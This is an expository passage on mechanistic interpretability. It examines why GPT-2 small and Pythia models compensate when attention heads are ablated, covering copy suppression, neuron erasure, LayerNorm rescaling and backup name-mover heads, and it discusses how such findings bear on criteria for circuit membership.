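*D* is the direct contribution lost when the heads are ablated. *R* is the amount by which copy-suppression heads subtract less, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation. The equation holds by definition, so it shows where the repair came from but not why it happened. *B* also combines neurons that subtract less with heads that add more, which have different implications for counting components.

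### Copy suppression

After "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small's earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that this is the head's main role on ordinary text as well as in the IOI task. In an IOI sentence, it suppresses "Mary", which the name movers predict.

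The head's weights show the same behaviour even when no sentences are used as input. McDougall and colleagues calculated what head 10.7 would write after attending to each token in the vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. They then tested what the head attends to when its query is the vector that represents a prediction of a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was that same token.

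*Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* tests how much of head 10.7's effect copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head does. The test keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers the attended token's logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. What remained preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities, relative to a baseline that mean-ablated the head's direct effect.

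The percentage depends on the measure. In the published version of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report 82% for the head's net effect on the model's prediction error, but 45% when they count increases and decreases in error separately instead of letting them cancel. The same stripping procedure preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other late heads, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if the procedure preserved none of an unrelated head's effect.

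McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of self-repair in the IOI task by dividing the change in its contribution after the ablation by the total change. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, accounted for 39%. Applying that share to the 2.24 logits of repair in *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives about 0.87 logits, which would cover most of the 1.16 that came from heads on neither the name-mover nor the backup list. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may not have ablated the same heads. McDougall and colleagues' text describes an ablation of all three name movers, but the caption to their chart mentions only those in layer 9, and the chart includes 10.0 among the later heads.

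Copy suppression also helps explain why 10.7's effect became positive in the 2022 knockout. A head that merely stops subtracting can recover no more than it had been subtracting, so this alone cannot raise its effect above zero. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, copy-suppression heads recovered 0.32 of the 0.41 logits they had been subtracting. Without the name movers' signal, however, these heads attend about equally to the two names, so they lower both. If 10.7 attended slightly more to "John", its contribution would become positive, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

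The release of copy suppression is no reason to add a head to the circuit. Both negative name movers are already among the circuit's 26 heads because they lower the correct answer's logit in the intact model, and they follow the same rule before and after the ablation. They also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a word, 11.10 has less left to suppress, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

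This cause is much weaker in large models. Gupta and colleagues found that copy suppression removed 1.1 logits from the answer in Pythia-410M, about 25% of the final logit difference, but only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in Pythia-12B. When they removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each model, the resulting drop in copy suppression made up for about 73% of the loss in Pythia-410M and little more than 10% in Pythia-12B. McDougall and colleagues had earlier seen weaker copy suppression in Llama-2. On IOI sentences, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions showed no clear division between heads that help and heads that hurt.

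Gupta and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. They read off each model's provisional answer after every layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was greatest at the last layer. Suppression may therefore correct an overshoot that large models mostly avoid. The overshoot and the suppression also tended to develop together during training, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether one caused the other.

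### Erasure by MLP neurons

Neurons can produce the same kind of compensation. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds *x* and a later one, which can be a neuron, subtracts 0.7*x*. They call it anti-erasure when an ablation stops the subtraction.

One experiment looked for the neurons responsible by ablating head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, it identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Usually this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole almost always raised the correct logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the fact that this neuron lowered it.

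A handful of neurons can account for a large share of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens in a test on Llama-7B, the strongest of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons alone made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda ran similar tests on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and report that the top few neurons could often account for the vast majority of the layer's net repair, though they call this observation anecdotal.

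Roughly 60% of the neurons in these layers barely changed, and the other 40% made small changes that largely cancelled out, so the net repair understates the total change. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half of that total, counting both increases and decreases. Anti-erasure doesn't explain all of the repair, because in Llama-7B the top neuron was the only leading one that typically lowered the correct logit before the ablation.

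The neurons that compensate also vary from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 and listed, for each token, the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists, although the same neurons often recurred within a prompt. This pattern would make sense if each neuron suppresses a particular group of related words.

A count of attention heads excludes these neurons. Even in a count of neurons, anti-erasure would be a poor reason to add one, because the neuron was already subtracting before the ablation. The neuron belongs in an account of the intact model, where it limits how much the head's signal affects the output. There is also no short list of neurons to add, because those that contribute most on one prompt may contribute little on the next.

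MLP erasure probably matters little for the name movers in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers changed the combined contribution of everything except attention heads by only −0.04 logits. Changes in individual neurons could have cancelled out within that total, but the MLPs as a group did not supply the repair. In the Chinchilla model, the MLPs supplied almost all of the repair when the researchers ablated layer 23.

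### Rescaling by the final normalisation

A model can appear to repair itself even when no head or neuron changes its output. Before the model computes the logits, LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides the remaining components' outputs by a smaller number, which increases their effect on the logits.

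Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head with nothing after it except this step. The new logit is *S*/*S*′ times the sum of the old logit and the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives the change:

*Change in logit* = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × *old logit* + (*S*/*S*′) × *change in direct effect*

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so the usual equation gives 0.29 logits of self-repair. A 2% increase in the scale offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit, not just the part the head supplied.

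The stream shrinks because components' outputs often point in similar directions. If a head is strongly predicting the right word, other components probably are too, so its output lines up with much of the stream. An output from unrelated text is unlikely to do so. Among the tokens where head 11.2 of Pythia-160M contributed most, the scale ratio was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

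Zero ablation can badly distort the normalisation scale. Zeroing a single head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shrank the residual stream by around 5%. In this model, the last attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the normalisation can respond to a head in the last layer. Yet zeroing a head that had been raising the correct logit made that logit rise further on some tokens.

#### Thirty per cent or less than five

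Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. To get this figure, they capped each token's value between 0 and 100%. They acknowledge that it could also mean normalisation exceeds the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens and does little on the others. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the worked example, normalisation makes up for 58% of the direct effect but accounts for 100% of the self-repair.

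*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts the contribution of normalisation at no more than 4.5%. Ahmad and colleagues studied how language models judge whether a statement is true. They took one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict and replaced their values with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, or with exaggerated versions of them. They then measured how much this changed a later neuron's effect on the verdict.

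Normalisation alone would multiply the later neuron's effect by a positive factor, so it could not change the effect's sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron's effect went from −2.86 to +4.08, a change of 6.94. The measured factor was 0.89, which on its own would have moved the effect to about −2.55. That is a change of 0.315, or 4.5% of the total. In half of the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation would have changed the effect in the wrong direction.

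| | Around 30% | At most 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace one head's output with its output on unrelated text | Swap in one or two neurons' values from a statement with the opposite truth value |
| Models | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Text | Ordinary text | True and false statements |
| Percentage of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in a later neuron's effect |

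The two figures are percentages of different things, so they don't contradict each other. The interventions can also affect *S* differently. Deleting a signal tends to shrink the stream, but a swap puts an opposing signal in its place. In the exaggerated versions this signal can be larger than the original, and the stream may grow, as it did in the Qwen example. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not carry over to ablations that delete a signal. Since researchers have mostly used zero and mean ablation on the name movers, the low ceiling is no reason to ignore normalisation there.

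The choice of score probably matters more. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of a single token, which can be large, whereas IOI studies measure the difference between two logits. With a scale ratio of 1.02, the first term of the formula adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56. Gupta and colleagues removed varying numbers of name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, and normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits. When they removed more than about 140 heads, it made the loss slightly worse.

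Rescaling adds no heads to the count, and it cannot have created the backup name movers. Their combined contribution tripled in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Normalisation could do that only if *S* fell to a third of its original value, which would also triple every other surviving contribution. Nor could it have moved the 133 unlisted heads' total from −0.77 to +0.39. Rescaling could mislead someone in a borderline case, such as a head just below the 2% threshold, and Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the scale fixed during an ablation to avoid this.

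### Another head does the job

The remaining possibility is that a head which contributed little before the ablation now supplies the answer. This is the best reason to add a component to the list. The freezing test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* showed that the damaged model relies on the increased contributions of the eight backup name movers, so a list without them would be incomplete.

The same kind of test can show how much other heads matter relative to copy suppression. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, freezing the main responding heads in one run and the copy-suppression heads as well in another. The figures below are calculated from their results.

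| Model | Extra loss with the responding heads frozen | Further loss with copy suppression frozen too |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.30 | 0.14 |

In the two smallest models, most of the protection came from copy suppression. In the largest, more came from other heads, but the models in between show no steady trend. The split depends partly on the order of freezing, because each group of heads can respond to changes in the other. In Pythia-1.4B, freezing also slightly reduced the initial damage, so that row is less comparable with the others. Even so, every model lost some protection when the responding heads could not adjust, so the release of copy suppression does not fully explain the compensation in any of them.

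#### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda mainly suggest the iterative inference hypothesis to explain why spare heads are available. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer, and each layer acts to reduce the draft's error. Several heads in different layers can do the same job. The first to receive the relevant signal does it and leaves a sign that the job is done, which makes later heads less active. Ablating the first head would remove this sign but leave the original signal, so a later head would do the job.

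The backup name movers fit this description fairly well. They also move names on ordinary text without any ablation, so they do more than compensate for ablated heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names too. Giving them this input has the same effect as zeroing every component between the two groups, and the result suggests that both groups respond to the same signal.

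McDougall and colleagues found further support in the weights. When the name movers copy a name, their output makes the backup heads attend less to it and the negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy more of it, while the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. Both changes raise the correct name's logit.

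Some heads also become less active when they receive their own output. Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the residual stream that the head receives, then ran the model again. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the original output. This would be expected if the output includes a signal that the task is already done. But other heads became more active when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of the two responses.

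It is much less clear what the sign consists of. Most backup heads must be responding to something in the name movers' output other than the prediction of "Mary", which controls copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of that output that points towards "Mary" and passed the rest to the later heads' queries, and this made little difference to most backup heads. The researchers did not identify what these heads respond to instead.

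In a newer test, Gupta and colleagues removed the name-retrieving heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads, leaving it available to every other component. If the backups were reading a "done" signal directly from those heads, they should have contributed more. But their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although it rose when the researchers ablated the name-retrieving heads completely. The information may reach the backups through other components, in which case a direct signal from one head to the next doesn't fully explain the compensation.

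The hypothesis also seems wrong for some jobs. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, perhaps because models need them on almost every prompt. Later ablations of induction heads in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gave mixed results on this point. The S-inhibition heads are also an awkward case, because they depend on earlier heads and feed into later ones, which makes their job harder to pass to the next layer.

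If iterative inference is right about the name movers, it is reasonable to add the backups to the circuit but not to treat them as a separate kind of component, since they would be name movers that come later. It would also be hard to know where to stop adding heads, because the relevant group would include every head that can move a name, and the 2022 knockout revealed only those that became active after one ablation.

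### Dropout and the origin of backup heads

Iterative inference describes how backups might work, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a cause, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A model that regularly loses parts should benefit from having others that can do the same job, so backup heads would be a natural result.

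*The Hydra Effect* tested whether dropout is necessary for self-repair. The Chinchilla model compensated for lost attention layers even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout or the related technique of skipping whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. The result rules out dropout as the only cause of self-repair, but dropout could still make backups more common or more effective in models that use it.

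The Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, provide a hint of this. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in them, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. However, the models differ in another relevant way. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Pythia uses separate matrices. Sharing the matrix may make GPT-2 more likely to predict the current word again, and so create more need for suppression.

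McGrath and colleagues offer a replacement hypothesis, "natural dropout". Training changes all of a network's parts at once, and an update might occasionally break one of them. Backups would then be useful during training even if nobody ablated the finished model. They present this as conjecture and did not test it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small models trained only on clean number sequences could often recover from corrupted ones, which shows that a network can tolerate corruption it was not trained on. But they corrupted the input rather than the network, so this is weak evidence about backup heads.

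Training may also not favour repair itself. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves deliberately, but became more doubtful when they found that part of the effect came from LayerNorm. An ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and some of the compensation may be an accident of how the remaining parts fit together. LayerNorm's rescaling is plainly an accident of this kind, but it is harder to say whether the backup name movers are. A direct test of dropout's role would require two models that differ only in dropout, and none of these researchers trained such a pair.

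## Whether backup heads switch on or were active all along

Researchers have described the backup name movers in two ways. The first is that they are dormant and do nothing for the task until the name movers fail. Wang and colleagues introduced them this way in 2022, as heads that copy names "but only when regular Name-Mover Heads are ablated", and *Conditional Co-Ablation* still calls them dormant. The second is that a later head always responds to the name movers' signal and contributes less when that signal is stronger. Removing the signal then raises the head's contribution without switching anything on.

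A single ablation can't distinguish a gradual response from a switch. Head 10.6's direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are missing, which gives one point at full signal strength and one at zero. A straight line passes through both, but so does a curve that stays at 0.07 until the signal is nearly gone and then jumps. The two possibilities differ only at intermediate strengths. At half strength, the line predicts 0.14, while a switch predicts either 0.07 or 0.21.

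Gong and colleagues tested partial damage by scaling down the name movers' outputs in four steps. At each step, they measured how much further the logit difference fell, on average, when they also ablated one of the eight backups.

| Strength of the name movers' output | Average loss from ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.104 |

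The loss grows by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, with no jump. So the study that calls these heads dormant also contains good evidence that they respond gradually. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many sentences, so they could still rise evenly if the heads switched on suddenly but at different strengths for different heads or sentences.

### Setting the signal to a chosen level

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* examines the shape of the response head by head. Ahmad and colleagues use pairs of sentences with opposite answers. For the IOI task, the two sentences differ only in that Mary and John trade places. They record the outputs of the primary components, which they call the core, on each sentence. They can then run the model on the first sentence while setting the core to any blend of the two outputs.

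They describe each blend by a level. At +1 the core has its normal output, and at −1 it has its output from the partner sentence, so its signal favours the wrong name. Level 0 is the midpoint, where the core favours neither. For a component whose output is a single number, such as a neuron, the level of any value is:

*Level* = (*value* − *midpoint*) / half the difference between the normal and partner values

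Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on one sentence and 1 on its partner. The midpoint is 3 and half the difference is 2. Setting the neuron to 3 gives a level of 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a level of (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5, which is beyond a complete reversal (−1). Zero ablation of this neuron would therefore inject a strong signal for the wrong answer instead of removing the signal.

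Mean ablation has a milder version of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating name mover 9.6 or 9.9 produces a level very close to 0 for the median pair of sentences. But the level falls outside −1 to +1 for 8% of pairs when 9.9 is ablated and 40% when 9.6 is ablated. This happens when a head's outputs on the two sentences are so similar that even a small change is large compared with the difference between them.

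With the core held at a chosen level, Ahmad and colleagues measure a later component's contribution. They record the logit difference, replace the later component's output with its output on the partner sentence, and record the logit difference again. The fall is the component's contribution at that level. The core is disturbed in both runs, so the damage from disturbing it cancels out. They repeat this at several levels and fit a straight line:

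*E* = *own* + *γ* × *level*

*E* is the contribution, and *own* is what the component contributes when the core favours neither answer. The slope, *γ*, is how much the contribution changes per unit of the core's signal. The fit allows a different *own* for each sentence in the pair but only one slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

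Take an invented head with *own* = 0.3 and *γ* = −0.2:

| Level of the core's signal | Contribution |
|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | 0.1 |
| +½ | 0.2 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0.3 |
| −½ | 0.4 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.5 |

The head follows the same rule at every level of the signal, and removing the signal triples its contribution, from 0.1 to 0.3. Anyone who compared only the intact and ablated models would probably mistake this increase for a backup head switching on.

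### A negative slope does not mean a harmful head

The invented head helps at every level, including the normal one, even though its slope is negative. The slope measures how the contribution changes. The contribution in the normal model is *own* + *γ*, which is positive whenever *own* is large enough to outweigh the slope.

Other counterweights do harm the normal model's answer. In the main experiments, which used true and false statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B had an *own* of −0.33 for true statements and a slope of −0.73. Its fitted contribution was −1.06 at the normal level, −0.33 with no signal and +0.40 with the signal reversed. The neuron pushes against whichever verdict the core supports, so it helps when the core supports the wrong one.

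Ahmad and colleagues describe counterweights as already opposing the core in the undisturbed model. This is true of the part of a head's contribution that depends on the core, which is −0.2 for the invented head at the normal level, but the head as a whole does not have to oppose the core. Most backup name movers help, but a reader could easily take "counterweight" to mean that they push towards "John".

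### The results for ten heads in GPT-2 small

For the IOI test, Ahmad and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences and took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, the only layers whose heads can respond to a change in layer 9. Nine of them belong to the 2022 circuit. The tenth, 11.6, is not among the original eight backup name movers, but it appears as one in their results, and Gong and colleagues also found evidence that it acts as one.

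Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested many of the same heads without graded levels. On 1,000 sentences, they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names and measured the fall in the logit difference, both with the three name movers intact and with them ablated. The last column below gives their results where they reported them.

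| Head | Role in the 2022 circuit | Slope | Effect of the head before and after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | −1.25 → +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | −0.36 → +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | +0.05 → +0.31 |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (not reliable) | |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Rises by 0.07 |
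| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Changes by 0.02 at most |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (not reliable) | Rises by 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (not reliable) | Changes by 0.02 at most |

Seven of the ten heads fit the line, and all seven are counterweights. In the main experiments, 68 of 81 components had reliable slopes, and 16 of those were relays.

The experiment's clearest result is for head 10.7, which nobody had classed as a backup. Its slope is seven times the next largest, and its contribution rises by 0.89 logits when the core's signal goes from normal to zero. Copy suppression would produce this rise, because it weakens when the prediction it opposes weakens. The slopes of the six backups in the table add up to only 0.26.

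Head 10.0 is one of the three primary name movers, but it also meets the definition of a backup head because it contributes more when heads 9.6 and 9.9 lose their signal.

The response of the second negative name mover, 11.10, was curved at first. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the core's signal reached it mainly through 10.7, which was itself changing. When they added 10.7 to the core and set all three heads together, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened to −0.27. A head that gives a flat or odd result can therefore still respond strongly to the core, with another head masking the response.

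#### Backups that hardly respond

Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found none for 10.1, or for 10.10 and 9.0, whose effects were about the same with or without the name movers. These three heads are among the four backups that most resemble name movers in the intact model. They look more like weak name movers that have the same small effect in either condition than like spares that switch on when the name movers are removed.

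Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, could not have changed their output when the name movers were ablated. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so they read the residual stream before any name mover has written to it. The ablation can change how much they affect the answer only through later steps, such as MLP layers or the final normalisation. They could still qualify as backups in 2022 because the 2% rule required a large enough effect after the ablation, whether or not that effect had increased.

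The other six backups must therefore account for almost all of the 1.11-logit increase that Gong and colleagues measured, but their slopes predict only 0.26. The two figures are on different scales, because the measurement sums direct contributions after zeroing three name movers, while the prediction changes only which name two of those movers favour and lets later components respond. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the slopes miss part of what these heads do.

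The results disagree most clearly on head 10.6. Its contribution grew in both of the studies that ablated the name movers, but its slope in the graded experiment was close to zero. The missing name mover, 10.0, can't be the reason, because it is in the same layer as 10.6. A possible explanation is that the core still writes a mixture of "Mary" and "John" even at level 0. A head that responds to the presence of a name, regardless of which name it is, would have a slope near zero in this test but would respond when researchers zero the whole output. That would fit the earlier finding by McDougall and colleagues that most backups respond to something other than the prediction of "Mary".

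### How far to trust the straight line

Because of the same gap, the experiment could also miss a genuine switch. If a backup came on only when the name movers stopped writing altogether, no level between +1 and −1 would trigger it. Gong and colleagues' graded test helps because it shrinks the whole output, and the backups' average response still rose evenly. Together, the two experiments make a sudden switch unlikely for the backups as a group, but they are less conclusive about any single head.

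Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the results at +1, 0 and −1, then checked it at +½ and −½. Of the 40 average contributions measured at these two levels, only two differed from the line's prediction by more than two standard errors, both for head 10.7. But the new levels lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve through the same points would also have predicted them well. The check is therefore stronger evidence against a large jump in the average response than for a straight line.

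Other smooth curves did better than a single straight line in the main experiments. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut the chi-squared prediction error to about a quarter of the single line's, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth. But the curvature was small, and allowing for it changed a typical slope by less than 3%, so the line is still a reasonable summary.

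Beyond −1, the responses flatten out. Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core as far as −7, and eight of the ten GPT-2 heads departed from their lines before that point. The exceptions, 10.1 and 10.6, had flat lines to begin with. Flattening is expected if a head's attention shifts gradually from one word to another, because the shift ends once all the attention has moved. Such a response is S-shaped, and it looks like a line when the curve is gentle and like a switch when it is steep. Linear and switch-like responses may therefore be extremes of one kind of behaviour, with the backups nearer the gradual end.

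The list of seven is less certain than the general pattern. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the normal level and refitted the lines, two of the ten heads no longer had reliable slopes. Head 8.10 gained a reliable slope, although it comes before the core and cannot respond to it. When they analysed the same task using the reference values from their main experiments, all ten heads passed. With so few heads, one model and one task, the difference between "seven of ten" and "ten of ten" reflects the choice of method more than it reflects GPT-2 small.

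The weights provide some independent support. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later head reads, without running the model on any sentences. Heads whose queries matched better tended to have larger slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten heads. Matches with the keys and values did not show this relationship. This suggests that the name movers influence later heads mainly by changing where they attend. The comparison is weaker evidence about the shape of the response, because the connections needed for a switch would also be in the weights.

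Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that couplings that exist before any ablation explain it. The evidence for such couplings is good for head 10.7 and a few of the backups. But they don't explain all self-repair, at least in GPT-2 small, where some backups barely respond to the signal and the measured slopes leave much of the increase unexplained.

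### Backup heads at work in the undamaged model

The eight backup heads are active while the name movers are working, so they aren't dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that, before any ablation, the backups supplied about 18% of the combined direct contribution of the backups and the three name movers. They placed an average of 0.19 of their attention on "Mary", compared with 0.03 for other heads.

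The size of the backup heads' output also varies with that of the name movers from sentence to sentence. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the strength of this correlation in the intact model, and a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time. They used the absolute correlation, so a backup's output could either grow or shrink as the name movers' output grows. Either pattern would be surprising if backup heads switched on only when the name movers failed.

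The group's total hides some differences between heads. Head 11.2 goes from hurting to helping, but even that change doesn't require a switch, because a line with a negative slope can cross zero.

The backups also move names in ordinary text, although Rushing and Nanda don't report how often. They inferred that the backups can move names but don't do so in IOI sentences. The second claim is too strong, because the backups do contribute there, but less than they could.

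Backup heads probably do more than compensate for damaged heads. Training adjusts a head only through its effect on the model's predictions, so it would not make a head that never affected those predictions good at copying names. Backup heads can affect predictions on ordinary text, whether or not they also protect the model from damage.

### What is left of the word "backup"

A proportional response conflicts with the terms "dormant" and "switches on", but less with "backup". If two people are carrying a table and one loosens their grip, the other, who was already bearing some of the weight, bears more of it and stops the table from falling. Similarly, a head can contribute in the normal model, respond smoothly to the name movers' signal and make up for part of that signal's loss.

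Backup heads protect the damaged model whether their contribution increases suddenly or gradually. Gong and colleagues' freezing test showed that the model relies on this increase, and the result would have been the same in either case.

The word "backup" wrongly suggests that these heads have a purpose and form a separate class of component. Nothing in these experiments indicates that the model detects damage. The heads also don't divide neatly into primaries and backups, since 10.0 responds like a backup while 9.0 and 10.1 behave like small name movers. "Backup" best describes what a head does after a particular ablation.

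### What each picture implies for counting

If the backup heads were completely dormant in the normal model, the three primary heads would be enough to explain how it moves the name, and the backups would be needed only to explain the damaged model. The backups would also be hard to find, because a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head until the primary heads are removed.

If backups are active all along, they belong in the account of the normal model, and the number of heads in that account depends on how small a contribution is worth listing. Head 10.6 contributes 0.07 of a logit difference of 2.57, or 2.7%. A 2% threshold on direct contributions would include it without a knockout experiment, while a 5% threshold would exclude it.

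A list of the heads would still not be enough to predict the effect of removing the three name movers. Someone who knew only what each head normally contributes would overestimate that effect about ninefold. They would also need to know how strongly each later head responds to the removal, including heads such as 10.7 that are already on the list for another reason. Much of the missing information is therefore about connections between known heads, which a count of heads leaves out.

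Of the eight documented backups, heads 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 contribute more once the name movers lose their signal, according to both studies that tested them individually. The evidence on 10.6 conflicts, and 10.10 shows a very small response, if any. Heads 9.0 and 10.1 have about the same effect whether or not the name movers have their signal, and 9.7 cannot change its output. If these last three heads belong in the circuit, it should be because of what they do in the intact model.

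## What makes a head a member of a circuit

Whether head 9.0 belongs in the IOI circuit depends on both what the head does and the rule for membership. Wang and colleagues proposed testing a circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a circuit can match the model's performance without containing any of the backup name movers.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

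All three tests compare average logit differences on IOI sentences. *F*(*M*) is the average for the full model, *M*, and *F*(*C*) is the average for the circuit, *C*, with every head outside it mean-ablated. A researcher can also ablate a set of heads, *K*, from both, which leaves *M* ∖ *K* and *C* ∖ *K*.

*Faithfulness gap* = |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

*Incompleteness score* = |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

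*Minimality score of head v* = |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

A circuit is faithful if it scores close to the full model. It is complete if the two stay close after losing the same heads, whichever of the circuit's heads those are. It is minimal if, for every head *v*, there is at least one set *K* whose removal makes *v* matter. (The paper's main text misprints the minimality formula, so the version above follows a figure caption.)

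Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which *K* is empty. Completeness is very hard to establish, because a single bad subset shows that the circuit is incomplete, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many for anyone to check. Minimality is fairly easy to pass, because the researcher needs to find only one favourable set for each head, among about 34 million.

### Two heads joined by an OR

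To explain completeness, Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits whose results feed into an OR operation. The simplest version has two heads, A and B, and an output of 1 if either is active:

| Active heads | Output |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Ablating head A or head B alone does not lower performance, but ablating both lowers it by 1. This circuit therefore has no members if a member is defined as a head whose removal on its own hurts performance.

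If the circuit is instead defined as the smallest set of heads that can do the task, it has one member, but the definition doesn't determine whether that member is A or B. Either head alone gives an output of 1, so its faithfulness gap is zero.

A circuit containing only A is not complete. When *K* is A, removing it leaves the circuit empty, with an output of 0, while the full model still has B and outputs 1, so the incompleteness score is 1, the largest possible. Only the circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because each head makes a difference of 1 once the other is gone, so by this rule the circuit has two members.

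Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend this analysis to AND gates, where the output is 1 only if both inputs are active. They also use a newer definition of completeness, under which a circuit is complete if removing it from the model destroys performance. They prefer it because testing too few sets *K* can make the original score unreliable. The number of heads depends on both the gate and the rule:

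| Rule for counting heads | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose removal alone changes the output | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest set that produces the output | 1 (either) | 2 |
| Smallest complete set, 2022 definition | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest complete set, newer definition | 2 | 1 (either) |

The two definitions of completeness agree about OR gates but not about AND gates. Under the newer definition, a single head from an AND gate counts as complete, although it can't produce the output by itself. A circuit described as complete in a recent paper may therefore fail the 2022 test.

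An OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough, can make automated circuit searches return different circuits from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran such searches on GPT-2 small 30 times with different random seeds, looking for connections between components rather than for heads. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, they compared standard searches with versions modified to find both sides of an OR gate. With ACDC, two circuits from the standard search differed by about 22 more connections than two from the modified one. With Edge Pruning, they differed by about 90 more. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra variation to OR gates. A search that only has to find one side will keep whichever side its search order or starting values happen to favour.

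Research on the IOI circuit found that OR gates almost always join connections from components with the same function. This fits the name movers and their backups.

### The backup name movers under each test

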